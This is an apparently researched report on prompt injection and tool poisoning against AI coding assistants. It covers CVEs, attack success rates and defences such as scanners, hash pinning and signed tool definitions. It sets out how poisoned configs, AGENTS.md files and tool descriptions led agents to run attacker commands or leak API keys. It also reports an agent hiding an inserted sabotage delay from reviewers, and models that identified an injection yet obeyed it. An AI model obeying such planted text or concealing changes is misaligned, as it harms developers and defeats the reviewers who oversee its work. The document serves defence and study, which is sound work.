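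That warning made the attack harder, so the researchers looked for a way to run a command before the developer answered it. Claude Code had settings that automatically approved a project's MCP servers, so that a team didn't have to approve the same servers on every machine. These settings could be in the project's own files, so an attacker could put a malicious server and its approval in the same repository. When the researchers did this, the calculator opened on top of the trust dialog before they had answered it. MITRE's *Claude Code's startup trust dialog could lead to Command Execution attack* (2025) rates the severity of this flaw, CVE-2025-59536, at 8.7 and lists version 1.0.111 as the fix.

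The third attack, CVE-2026-21852, stole the developer's Anthropic API key, the credential that identifies the paying account, without running a command. A project's settings could change the internet address where Claude Code sends its model requests. Claude Code sent several requests, each containing the key, before the developer had answered the trust dialog. If the settings contained the attacker's address, the key went to the attacker as soon as the developer started Claude Code in the folder.

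A thief can use such a key to run up a bill. The researchers found that the key also gave access to a team's shared files, because several Anthropic keys can share one workspace and its storage. The system blocked downloads of files that people had uploaded, but the researchers used the key to have Claude copy a file, and they could then download the copy.

MITRE's *Claude Code Leaks Data via Malicious Environment Configuration Before Trust Confirmation* (2026) rates this flaw only 5.3. That score assumes the flaw affects no system beyond Claude Code, which is hard to reconcile with access to a whole team's files. Both MITRE records include an assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which had seen no sign that anyone was exploiting the flaws when the records were published.

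After the fixes, Claude Code starts no project server and sends no request until the developer has given consent. But Antunovic's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, first published on the blog of a company called LucidShark, reports that Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI all remember a trusted folder in every later session, so today's approval also covers files that arrive next month. Researchers reported this to the three vendors, and each closed the report without a fix. Antunovic accepts that the tools are behaving as designed. Asking again after every change would be tiresome, since a busy project changes many times a day. Asking again only when a file that can start a program has changed would interrupt developers much less.

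### The same pattern in other editors

Windsurf, another AI code editor, had a flaw similar to CurXecute. Through this flaw, CVE-2026-30615, injected text could run a command by changing Windsurf's MCP configuration.

The broadest evidence comes from IDEsaster, a study by researcher Ari Marzouk that reported more than 30 flaws in AI coding tools, 24 of them with CVE numbers. Some of the attacks changed files unrelated to MCP. In GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Roo Code, a prompt injection could make the assistant edit the workspace settings, which the editor reads, and so execute code. The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, notes that such attacks need the assistant to write files without asking. That was the default for files inside the project, so the attack needed no action from the user and worked without the project being reopened.

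Vendors therefore have a harder task than the Cursor fixes suggest. Besides the MCP configuration, an editor has many settings that can name a program to run, and extensions add more. The vendor has to find all of them, because an attacker can use any that is left unprotected.

Marzouk advises developers to use these tools only with projects and files they trust. This is sound advice for someone working on a company's own code, but it is of little use to a developer who reviews contributions from strangers or who is checking a library because nobody has vetted it yet.

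The table lists the flaws for which a severity score and a fixed version are available. Some scores use version 3 of the severity scale and others use version 4, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Flaw | Product | What went wrong | Severity | Fixed in | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54135 (CurXecute) | Cursor | The assistant could add a server, which started without approval | 8.6 | 1.3.9 | SecurityWeek for the severity, NVD for the version |
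| CVE-2025-54136 (MCPoison) | Cursor | An approved entry could change without a new prompt | 7.2 | 1.3 | The Hacker News for the severity, Charikov and colleagues for the version |
| CVE-2025-59944 | Cursor | Different capital letters defeated the file's protection | 8.1 | 1.7 | Mondoo |
| CVE-2025-64109 | Cursor's command-line tool | A downloaded project's server started without a prompt | 8.8 | 2025.09.17 | INCIBE |
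| CVE-2025-59536 | Claude Code | A project's server started before the developer trusted the folder | 8.7 | 1.0.111 | MITRE |
| CVE-2026-21852 | Claude Code | The API key left before the developer trusted the folder | 5.3 | 2.0.65 | MITRE |

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

Researchers found nearly all of these flaws in tests, but on 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described an attempt on a real customer's machine. An AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder contained an instruction to install function-color, an npm package from a malware campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. Forever Security's monitoring software stopped the customer's coding agent from installing it.

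The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* reports that, near the end, the file presented the package as a tool the agent had to set up before starting the user's task. Xie and colleagues had used much the same pretext of a compulsory start-up step in their malicious tool.

Forever Security's researchers then tested the attacker's unaltered file on Codex in an isolated virtual machine. Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90 percent of attempts. The attack also registered an MCP server in the agent's own configuration, which combines the two routes. The instruction file gets the first command to run, and the server entry, which would remain even if AGENTS.md were deleted, runs the attacker's code again in later sessions.

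The researchers reproduced the attack on Claude Code with a similar instruction file, but they used the real malicious package only with Codex. They report that an agent that has rewritten its own configuration can then install malware or send the attacker its login token, which lets the attacker take over the account.

Nobody knows how the file reached the customer's machine, but the researchers showed that a web page could have put it there. A page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, and can choose the file's name and contents. On their test page, the download began when the visitor clicked away. The file does nothing until someone starts an agent in that folder.

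Forever Security says about half of its customers start agents in the Downloads folder, and that it counted more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions started there. Those customers are companies, so one employee may be enough to put a company in that half. The attack as described works only if the agent opens the folder where the file landed, so the report's executive summary overstates the risk when it says that everyone who uses both an assistant and a browser is exposed. *AGENTS.md in Downloads* (David, 2026) advises never starting an agent in Downloads and treating an instruction file like code that is about to run.

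Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that obeys the AGENTS.md file in its folder is working as designed. But its comparison of such files to executables suggests a possible remedy. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program that the browser has tagged as a download, and an assistant could check for the same tag before obeying an instruction file. This check would cover the Downloads folder but not projects fetched through Git, which normally adds no tag.

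In a related attack, researchers at NVIDIA wrote a compromised library that checks whether it is running under Codex and, if so, creates a malicious AGENTS.md file. In the demonstration, the file contained instructions for the agent to insert a five-minute delay into the program and leave the change out of its summary for reviewers. OpenAI acknowledged the report but replied that the attack did not add much to the risk of a compromised library. That is fair with regard to access, since the library, like a malicious local server, already runs its own code on the machine, and the agent mainly helps to disguise the sabotage. But it does not apply to the Downloads attack, where the attacker has no code on the machine until the agent installs it.

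### The dispute over local servers

In April 2026, the security company OX Security argued that MCP itself has a design flaw because its local transport starts a server by running whatever command it receives. Anthropic replied that this behaviour is intended and that developers who build on MCP are responsible for checking the command first.

The best argument for OX Security's position is that Cursor, Codex, Windsurf and Anthropic's Claude Code all let a command reach the launcher without proper approval. If Anthropic, which created MCP, overlooked the danger in its own product, thousands of smaller developers will too. A safeguard in the shared software kits would reach all of them at once, whereas fixes now arrive one product at a time, usually after a researcher has found the vulnerability.

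The danger is greater for a developer who builds a website on MCP. If the site lets customers add their own servers and passes each entry to the local transport, any customer can run commands on the company's machine without deceiving a model or a person. A developer who thinks of the entry as a setting might easily build such a site.

Anthropic can answer that the local transport exists to start programs. The software that starts them cannot determine whether the developer typed a command, a colleague committed it or a manipulated model wrote it, and only the client has that information. Filtering commands would also achieve little, because many legitimate entries use npx. A filter that allowed npx would let through almost any package, and one that blocked it would break many servers. Several of the attacks also did not use MCP's launcher. Claude Code's hooks, its changeable API address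 and the workspace settings in IDEsaster would have been just as dangerous without MCP's local transport.

The fixes that worked were changes to the clients. Cursor began asking for approval again when a configuration entry changed, and Claude Code began waiting for the user's answer before starting a server. Neither fix changed how MCP starts a program, which supports Anthropic's view that the fault was in the clients.

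The MCP specification could require every client to display the full command, get approval before running it and ask again if it changes. A client that followed those rules would have stopped MCPoison, the automatic approvals in Claude Code and the last step of CurXecute. The specification cannot force anyone to comply, but developers new to MCP would learn from a written requirement that the entry is a command, and a customer's security reviewers could test whether a client meets it.

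## How often the attacks succeed

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the assistant does what the attacker wanted. It is a better guide to the risk than a demonstration, which proves only that an attack worked on one version of one product. Published rates range from 0 to 100 percent, partly because assistants and models differ and partly because researchers define success differently.

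### Seven clients, four attacks

In *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?*, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) tested seven MCP clients in November 2025. For each test, they connected the client to a malicious server and typed a harmless request, such as adding two numbers. They rated the client "safe" if it prevented the attack, "partial" if the attack ran with warnings or limits, and "unsafe" if the attack finished undetected. The threat-modelling paper by Huang and colleagues describes the same kind of tests run from the same code, so it is not an independent result.

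The first two attacks were the poisoned addition tool and the tool that logged a developer's activity. The third used a tool for checking an account balance to make the model display a harmless-looking link that would send the user's account number to the attacker. The fourth used a tool that supposedly updated system settings, but its description contained instructions for the model to download and run a script first.

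| Client | Model | Reading secret files | Logging activity | Deceptive link | Running a remote script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Partial | Safe | Safe |
| Claude Code | Sonnet 4.5 | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Continue | Sonnet 4.5 | Safe | Safe | Partial | Safe |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partial | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Cline | Sonnet 4.5, Grok Code Fast 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Unsafe |
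| Langflow | Opus 4 | Partial | Partial | Safe | Partial |
| Cursor 1.6.45 | Several, by default | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

(Continue is a coding extension for VS Code. Langflow is a visual builder for AI applications, not a coding assistant.)

Cursor failed all four tests. Huang and colleagues consider Claude Desktop and Cline the most secure, but Cline's high rank depends more on its clear warnings than on its test results. Cline and Cursor were the only clients to run the remote script, while Claude Code, Continue and Gemini CLI had no unsafe results.

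Some of the verdicts are weaker evidence than they seem. Cursor and Cline ran the script "when explicitly instructed", which suggests that the hidden text was not enough and the tester had to ask them to run it. Both also refused web addresses that looked obviously malicious. Claude Code and Gemini CLI avoided the deceptive link only because they run in a terminal, where the researchers could not produce one.

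The clients also ran different models. Huang and colleagues credit Sonnet 4.5, rather than the clients, with refusing to read the secret files in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue. Cursor was choosing among several models, so those models may have caused some of its failures. The paper doesn't state how many times the researchers ran each test. If they ran each test only once, a client that fails half the time could have been rated either safe or unsafe.

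### Getting six assistants to run a command

Xie and colleagues measured the success rate of their two-channel attack, which works through a malicious tool's description and its result. They started each attempt with the harmless request for a maze game and made up to ten attempts for each pairing of an assistant with a model. An attempt counted as a success when the assistant called its shell tool with the attacker's command.

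They first tested releases from late 2025. They later tested 2026 releases of every assistant except GitHub Copilot, because GitHub had suspended new individual subscriptions. This table gives the success rates with the older models.

| Assistant | Release | Sonnet 4 | Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Vendor's own model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Older | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | – |
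| Cline | Newer | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | – |
| Windsurf | Older | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 | – | 1.0 |
| Windsurf | Newer | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 | – | 1.0 |
| Cursor | Older | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Cursor | Newer | 0.1 | 0.2 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Code | Older | 0.6 | 0.7 | – | – | – | – |
| Claude Code | Newer | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – | – |
| Copilot | Older | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | – | – |
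| Trae | Older | – | – | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | – |

On the older releases, the attack worked at least twice in ten attempts in all 25 pairings and succeeded 73 percent of the time on average. The version of the attack that put everything in the tool's description succeeded 10 percent of the time on average and never worked in 18 of the pairings.

The researchers also ran the attack on the newer releases with models from 2026:

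| Newer release of | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.2 | Grok 4.20: 1.0 |
| Windsurf | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.1 | – |
| Trae | – | – | 1.0 | 0.0 | – |
| Cursor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Composer 2: 0.0 |
| Claude Code | 0.0 | 0.0 | – | – | – |

The average attack success rate here is 26 percent, but hardly any of the 18 pairings are near it. Eleven have a rate of zero and four have a rate of 100 percent.

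### What ten attempts can prove

A rate of 0.0 in these tables means that ten attempts failed. Suppose the attack really succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent. The chance of ten failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. The highest *p* that would still produce such a run 5 percent of the time comes from

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

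A pairing that scored zero in ten attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 26 percent (a one-sided 95 percent bound). At that rate, a poisoned tool that reached a thousand developers would succeed against about 260 of them, assuming one attempt on each. By the same reasoning, ten successes out of ten show only that the true rate is at least 74 percent. Showing that a rate is below 1 percent would require 299 attempts without a success.

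Ten attempts are enough to detect a large difference between releases. With Sonnet 4.5, attacks on Claude Code succeeded seven times in the older release and never in the newer one. If the two releases were equally vulnerable, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). Cursor's fall from ten successful attacks to two would be even less likely by chance. Windsurf's rise from nine to ten is too small to indicate a real change.

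Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did not run the command in any of their 40 combined attempts in Cline and Windsurf. If the attack had the same success rate in all four pairings of model and client, pooling the attempts would narrow the estimate a little, to below about 7 percent. But repeating one attack doesn't show how the models would respond to a different one, and an attacker can rewrite the text.

### Client or model

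Xie and colleagues conclude that progressive disclosure, which the newer Cursor and Claude Code use, is "the decisive defense layer". They consider the model's own training helpful but insufficient.

The same-model comparisons partly support them. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 1.0 to 0.2 in Cursor and from 0.7 to 0.0 in Claude Code, and Sonnet 4 fell about as far. Sonnet 4.5 remained at 1.0 in Cline and was no safer in Windsurf, so the change must have come from the clients rather than from unannounced improvements to the models on Anthropic's servers. Progressive disclosure is a plausible cause, but the clients also changed in other ways during the months between releases, and the researchers did not test the feature by itself.

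But when the client stays the same, changing the model can determine whether the attack succeeds. On the newer version of Cline, the attack succeeded every time with Sonnet 4.5 and never with Sonnet 4.6. The success rate dropped in the same way on Windsurf. Xie and colleagues write that assistants without such a redesign "remain exposed regardless of the backend" (the model used), but their own zero success rates for Cline and Windsurf with Sonnet 4.6 contradict this.

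Either the model or the client could stop this particular attack. A defense in the client has the advantage of helping whichever model the developer picks. Gemini 3.1 Pro ran the command every time in Cline, Windsurf and Trae, but only three times in ten in the newer Cursor. That is a large improvement, but the attack still succeeds too often for developers to rely on Cursor to stop it.

On the older releases, GPT-5 ran the command nine times in ten in Cursor but twice in ten in Cline and Trae. Xie and colleagues point to the system prompts. Cline's and Trae's restrict which commands the model may run, for example by requiring confirmation for commands from outside sources, while Cursor's has no comparable rule. But with Grok 4 and both Sonnets, the attack succeeded every time in Cline despite its rule, so a written rule seems to help only if the model follows it during an attack.

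#### Twelve set-ups and eighteen models

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026), a much larger study, attributes differences in attack success mainly to the model. In July 2026, the researchers ran 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using eleven frameworks (software libraries for building agents) and OpenAI's programming interface without a framework. None of these is a coding assistant, but the agents had similar tools for reading files and sending web requests, and the researchers planted a secret in the files.

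Of 9,215 tests that gave a result, 22.9 percent counted as successful attacks. The models varied enormously:

| Model | Successful attacks | Tests with a result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2 | 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10 | 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 534 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44 | 354 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77 | 530 | 14.5% |
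| Llama 4 Maverick | 235 | 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 245 | 493 | 49.7% |

The rates hardly varied between frameworks. Nine of the twelve set-ups had rates between 23 and 26 percent, and Shaikh and Montaruli found no code in any of them meant to catch a poisoned description. They conclude that all the resistance came from the models. *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) cites another study in which the software around the model explained only 0.5 percent of the variation in safety.

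This is compatible with the Cursor and Claude Code results. The frameworks all passed the full description to the model, so there was no client defence to measure. Accidental differences in the frameworks' behaviour did change the success rate. Pydantic AI refuses to load a tool with the same name as an existing one, which blocked 14 of the scenarios and lowered its rate to 16.6 percent. AG2 rarely completed the outgoing calls that the attacks needed and had a rate of 4.6 percent. The averages also don't show some large effects on individual models. Llama 4 Maverick's rate differed by as much as 36.5 percentage points among the nine similar set-ups.

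The secret reached the researchers' server in 255 tests, or about 3 percent of the total. In most of the other attacks that the study counted as successful, the agent made the call the attacker wanted but nothing arrived at that server, often because the call went to a dummy tool that recorded it and sent nothing on. The 3 percent is therefore a minimum rate of theft, and the 22.9 percent success rate measures how often the agent started to follow the attacker's instructions.

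In four of its ten failures, Sonnet 5 identified the text as a prompt injection but made the call anyway. Claude Code had done something similar when it dismissed its own safety check.

The very low rates for the newest Claude models may partly reflect training on similar attacks. Shaikh and Montaruli, who built their scenarios from published techniques, acknowledge this possibility. Instructions in invisible characters, which had fooled Claude in an earlier demonstration, failed in all 209 tests. This result would be expected if model makers train against known techniques, and it provides little evidence about how the models would handle new ones.

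### MCPTox and its near-zero results

The most cited success rates come from *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,348 test cases built on 45 real MCP servers and 353 of their tools. *MCPTox* tested 16 models, four of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning, and counts these as 20 agents. The average success rate was 36.5 percent, and the highest was 72.8 percent, for OpenAI's o1-mini.

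In each case, a poisoned tool description is written to make the model misuse a legitimate tool. The researchers put the description into the model's system prompt next to the server's real tools, gave the model an ordinary request, and looked at the calls it wrote. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a legitimate tool to do what the attacker wanted. They counted a call to the poisoned tool as a failure because it would be less stealthy, so the rates leave out some cases in which the description influenced the model.

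| What the description tries to do | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Change a detail of a call the user wanted, such as an e-mail's recipient | 46.7% |
| Add a harmful step when the user asks for the poisoned tool's supposed function | 36.7% |
| Add a harmful step when the user asks for something else | 26.7% |

Attacks that changed a detail of the requested action worked best, probably because the model still did roughly what the user asked. The models rarely refused, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in under 3 percent of cases. Most unsuccessful attacks failed because the model ignored the poisoned text.

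In 2025, more capable models were often easier to fool. Turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate for the smallest Qwen3 model from 14.0 to 41.8 percent, which Wang and colleagues attribute to better instruction-following. This pattern no longer holds generally. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests, the newer Claude models did far better than the older ones, though Mistral's newest large model did worse than its predecessor.

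Xie and colleagues used the MCPTox attack for comparison, and it failed every attempt across all 32 pairings on the newer releases. The original figures could still be correct, because the two groups ran quite different tests.

Xie and colleagues kept only the template of the MCPTox attack. They replaced its goal with a command to download and run a script, which is much more suspicious than changing an e-mail address. In the original attacks, the user's request also matched the poisoned description. Wang and colleagues found that a description needs three parts to work: a condition for when to act, the harmful action, and a plausible reason for it. A request for a maze game, for example, does not match a condition about sending e-mail. Xie and colleagues also tested complete assistants, used none of the 16 original models, and counted an attack as successful only if the assistant called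 the shell tool with the attacker's command.

Attacks from two other benchmarks in the comparison, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, also had success rates at or near zero. Their texts were designed for tool results, and Xie and colleagues moved them into tool descriptions. Wang and colleagues had already tried this with InjecAgent and got success rates of 0.1 and 0.0 percent. In a description, nothing indicates when such a text applies. Li and colleagues report the same steep decline in success. The comparison therefore shows that old attack texts work poorly when moved into tool descriptions, but it is weak evidence that the assistants had become safe from poisoned descriptions.

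Attack success rates are hard to compare between studies. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded 70.9 percent of the time in MCPTox but 3.6 percent of the time in Shaikh and Montaruli's later tests. The model is unlikely to have been that much more resistant in the later tests. Shaikh and Montaruli required the agent to make a real call and did not check how often each model could complete the task without an attack, so R1's low rate may simply reflect poor tool use.

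### Poisoned rules files with approval turned off

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a system called AIShellJack to test poisoned rules files on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. These attacks didn't use MCP, but the successful ones ran commands in the developer's shell, as in the tests by Xie and colleagues.

The researchers wrote 314 instructions, each for a different hostile action, such as listing the machine's settings or creating a new user account. They placed each one in an ordinary rules file and presented it as a required first step for debugging. Then they opened a real open-source project, asked the assistant to refactor the code according to the rules, and logged the commands it ran. They had turned on automatic approval in both products.

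Cursor, choosing its own model, ran the hostile command in 66.9 to 84.1 percent of cases across five projects. On one of these projects, the researchers also compared the two products using the same models:

| Model | Cursor | GitHub Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 41.1% |

So the client mattered in 2025 as well. With 314 cases in each cell, gaps of 17 and 36 percentage points are unlikely to be due to chance, although the researchers ran each case only once.

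Their software counted an attack as successful when the command that ran partly matched the expected one. Two researchers checked 339 results by hand and reached the same result as the software in 99.1 percent of them. They also found that about nine in ten of the successful attacks had carried out the whole action. Attacks succeeded most often when the action looked harmless. Commands for exploring the machine succeeded in 91 percent of cases, attempts to access credentials in 68 percent, and attempts to send data out in 56 percent, though that last figure is based on only nine instructions per project.

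In a smaller test of 20 instructions, the attack succeeded 15 to 19 times across different developer requests, including ones that did not mention the rules file. The attacker's wording mattered much more, as removing parts of the story about a compulsory debugging step reduced the successes to one or none.

These rates describe developers who let their assistant run commands without asking for approval, which Liu and colleagues argue is common. For developers who read each command before approving it, the rates measure how often a hostile command would appear in the approval dialog. They don't measure how often those developers would approve it.

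### Attackers who keep trying

In all of these studies, the attack texts changed little or not at all between attempts. A real attacker can revise the text after seeing an attempt fail. Model makers simulate this with adaptive attacks and publish some of the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models.

In Anthropic's coding tests, adaptive attacks with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41 percent against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09 percent against Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026). Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by the company Gray Swan.

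How often attacks succeed can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without safeguards, 17.8 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, nearly every attack would have succeeded long before the 200th attempt, so in some scenarios the attack must have kept failing however often the attacker tried. A coding assistant with a built-in browser works in both settings, so its risk may be closer to that of a browser agent than the coding figures suggest.

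In August 2026, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05 percent of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Instructions hidden in e-mails, web pages, code repositories and tool results succeeded 3.77 percent of the time, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI had published a single robustness score for the earlier GPT-5.5, based on attacks it already knew. Each company designs its own attacks, so these figures don't show whether Fable 5 resists injection better than GPT-5.6.

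A low success rate also doesn't stop a patient attacker. *The Prompt Injection Quest to RCE with Fable-5 in Claude Code* (veganmosfet, July 2026) showed that an injection could still lead Fable 5 to run untrusted code without asking, though the model seemed more resistant than Opus 4.8.

The outside tests also lag behind the newest models. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and its system card has a section on prompt injection in agents, as the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) show. None of the outside studies described here tested Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra or Google's Gemini 4. The newest models Xie and colleagues ran inside real coding assistants were from the generation of Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and their Copilot results date from late 2025.

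## Screening tools and asking the developer for approval

A client has several chances to stop an attack before the model makes a harmful call. It can scan a tool's text for hidden instructions, check that its description hasn't changed since the developer approved it, withhold the description until the model needs it, or ask the developer to approve the call.

### Scanners

A scanner reads a tool's text and flags it if it looks like an attack. The crudest kind, a perplexity filter, measures only how predictable the words are. A language model gives each token a probability *p* based on the tokens before it, and

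perplexity = exp(average of −ln *p* over all tokens)

Gibberish scores high, so the filter can catch attacks that a program has assembled from odd strings of characters.

Xie and colleagues tested two perplexity filters, one scoring the whole tool description and the other scoring it in sections, against their two-channel attack, in which a malicious tool is disguised as part of the assistant's start-up. They set the threshold at the average perplexity of legitimate MCP tool descriptions. This is strict, because many legitimate descriptions score above that average, but both filters still missed all six versions of the attack, which is written in fluent English. The description used in ToolLeak, the same researchers' method for stealing system prompts, scored 18.78, well below the legitimate average. A threshold low enough to catch it would flag a great many legitimate tools.

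The researchers also tested Llama Prompt Guard 2, an open-source classifier trained to recognize prompt injection, and two scanners that look for suspicious command patterns in a tool's metadata and call records.

| Detector | What it reads | Versions of the attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, whole text | Description | 0 of 6 |
| Perplexity, in sections | Description | 0 of 6 |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Description | 6 of 6 |
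| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | Result | 5 of 6 |
| Agent-Scan | Metadata and record of calls | 6 of 6 |
| MCP Safety Scanner | Metadata and record of calls | 6 of 6 |

The one text that got past Prompt Guard was the tool result written for Cline. Prompt Guard also passed the ToolLeak description.

The perfect scores are weaker evidence than they look. All six versions come from one template and end in a command that downloads a script and runs it, which is about the easiest pattern to recognize. Xie and colleagues did not try to hide the attack, and they leave open whether the scanners would catch a disguised version. A scanner that looks for suspicious commands would probably find little in a description that only redirects e-mail. The test also covered only malicious text, so it does not measure the rate of false alarms.

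### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms matter because malicious tools are rare. Suppose that 1 tool in 1,000 is malicious, and that a scanner detects 95 percent of malicious tools and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. (These are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.) Out of 100,000 tools:

| | Malicious | Honest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 999 | 1,094 |
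| Passed | 5 | 98,901 | 98,906 |

Of the 1,094 flagged tools, 95 are malicious, or about 8.7 percent. Even if the scanner caught every malicious tool, the share would rise only to 9.1 percent. For half of the flagged tools to be malicious, the scanner would have to flag only about 1 in 1,000 benign tools.

The proportion of malicious tools is unknown, but it may be lower than in this example. Li and Gao's filter found very few poisoned descriptions, though it would have missed subtler ones. If 1 tool in 10,000 were malicious, fewer than 1 percent of the alarms would be real.

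Whether that is tolerable depends on how often the scanner runs. A security team that vets 500 tools before developers install them gets about five false alarms and can investigate each one. But vetting at installation doesn't cover tool results. If an assistant reads 500 tool results a day and the scanner has the same error rate, the developer gets five false alarms every day and will soon start dismissing them.

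Claude Code scans tool results without interrupting the developer. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a detector checks files, web pages, command output and responses from outside tools before the model reads them. If something looks like an injection, the detector adds a warning to the context. A false alarm does little harm, but the model can ignore a correct warning, as Claude Code did in the two-channel attack.

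### Pinning a description

A client does not need to recognize an attack to notice that a tool has changed. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing even one character produces a different fingerprint. When the developer approves a tool, the client can compute

*h*<sub>0</sub> = *H*(name, description, schema)

and store it. Each time the client fetches the tool list again, it computes the fingerprint again. If the new value differs from *h*<sub>0</sub>, the client withholds the tool and asks the developer to review it. Invariant Labs recommended this in the notification that introduced tool poisoning.

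This check reveals a rug pull carried out by changing a tool's description. In the earlier documentation server example, a client with a stored hash would have detected the added instruction on day 32, before the model read it. Clients have to add this check themselves because MCP does not require new approval when a definition changes, as Rashidi (2026) notes in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol*.

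The hash has to cover everything the server supplies to the model. A hash of the prose description alone would miss a change like Kosman's, which altered only a parameter's name.

Pinning doesn't help if the first version of the description was malicious. The developer approves the poisoned description, the client stores its hash, and every later check passes because the description hasn't changed. Pinning also doesn't cover tool results, which are supposed to differ between calls, or the code behind the description. The malicious line in postmark-mcp, for example, could work without any change to the description.

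Legitimate servers also update their tools, and every update triggers a request for review. Developers have a reasonable chance of spotting an added instruction if the client shows only the changed words, but showing the whole description again mostly adds another dialog to click through.

### Signed definitions

A hash shows that a text is the same as before, but it doesn't show who wrote it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, propose an extension to MCP that adds a digital signature. The tool's provider signs the complete definition with a private key. The definition includes the name, description, schema, a version number and the permissions the tool needs. The client then works through these steps:

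1. It checks the signature with the provider's public key and rejects the tool if the signature is invalid.
2. If the tool is new, it asks the developer to approve the definition and the permissions.
3. If the version number is the same as before but the hash is different, it reports tampering and asks again.
4. If the version number is higher, it asks the developer to approve the new version.
5. If the version number is lower, it logs a warning and follows a set policy, which may be to allow the tool, warn the developer or block it.
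6. After an approval, it stores the version, hash and permissions for next time.

The signature makes impersonation much harder because only someone with the maker's private key can sign as the maker, whereas anyone can copy a well-known tool's name and description. The person who put a copy of Postmark's server on npm could not have signed it as Postmark, so a client that checked for Postmark's key would have caught the copy.

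Bhatt and colleagues call this kind of impersonation "tool poisoning", so their claim that ETDI counters tool poisoning does not refer to hidden instructions. Whoever wrote the poisoned addition tool could sign its description with their own key, and the signature would be valid. Whether a client accepted the tool would then depend on who decides which keys the client trusts. Bhatt and colleagues suggest shipping the keys with the application or keeping them in a trusted registry, which leaves vetting to whoever runs the registry.

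ETDI can also include a hash of the tool's API contract, the formal description of the requests its backend accepts. If the provider changes the contract, the definition needs a new version and a new approval. But a provider can change what the code does without changing the contract. In the paper's example of a rug pull, a wallpaper tool starts searching the user's documents after a code update but keeps its old version number, and neither hash would have to change. The list of permissions would help only if something enforced it, and the paper proposes a separate policy engine to do that. Sharif has also proposed signing and pinning tool definitions in an Internet-Draft, which is not a standard.

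### Progressive disclosure

Even when a tool's description is pinned and signed, the model still sees its full description. Cursor and Claude Code now use progressive disclosure, which initially shows the model only the names of the tools. The description of tool *t*, *desc<sub>t</sub>*, enters the context only after the model has picked that tool.

The two-channel attack depended on the model reading the tool's description early, because the description contained the claim that the model had to call the tool before doing anything else. The tool's name indicated only that it managed the workspace. When a developer asks for a maze game, the model has no obvious reason to open such a tool, so it usually never reads the claim. If the model doesn't call the tool, it also never receives the tool result, which carries the second half of the attack.

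Progressive disclosure stops protecting the model once it picks a poisoned tool, because the client then loads the tool's full description. If the developer asks for a sum and the only addition tool is poisoned, the hidden instruction is delayed by one step. The description then stays in the context, where it can change how the model uses other tools, and the tool's result can add further instructions. An attacker can adapt by naming the tool after something developers often need, such as searching documentation.

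Progressive disclosure mainly protects against tools that are connected but irrelevant to the task. This is useful because a developer with ten servers may need only one or two for a given request.

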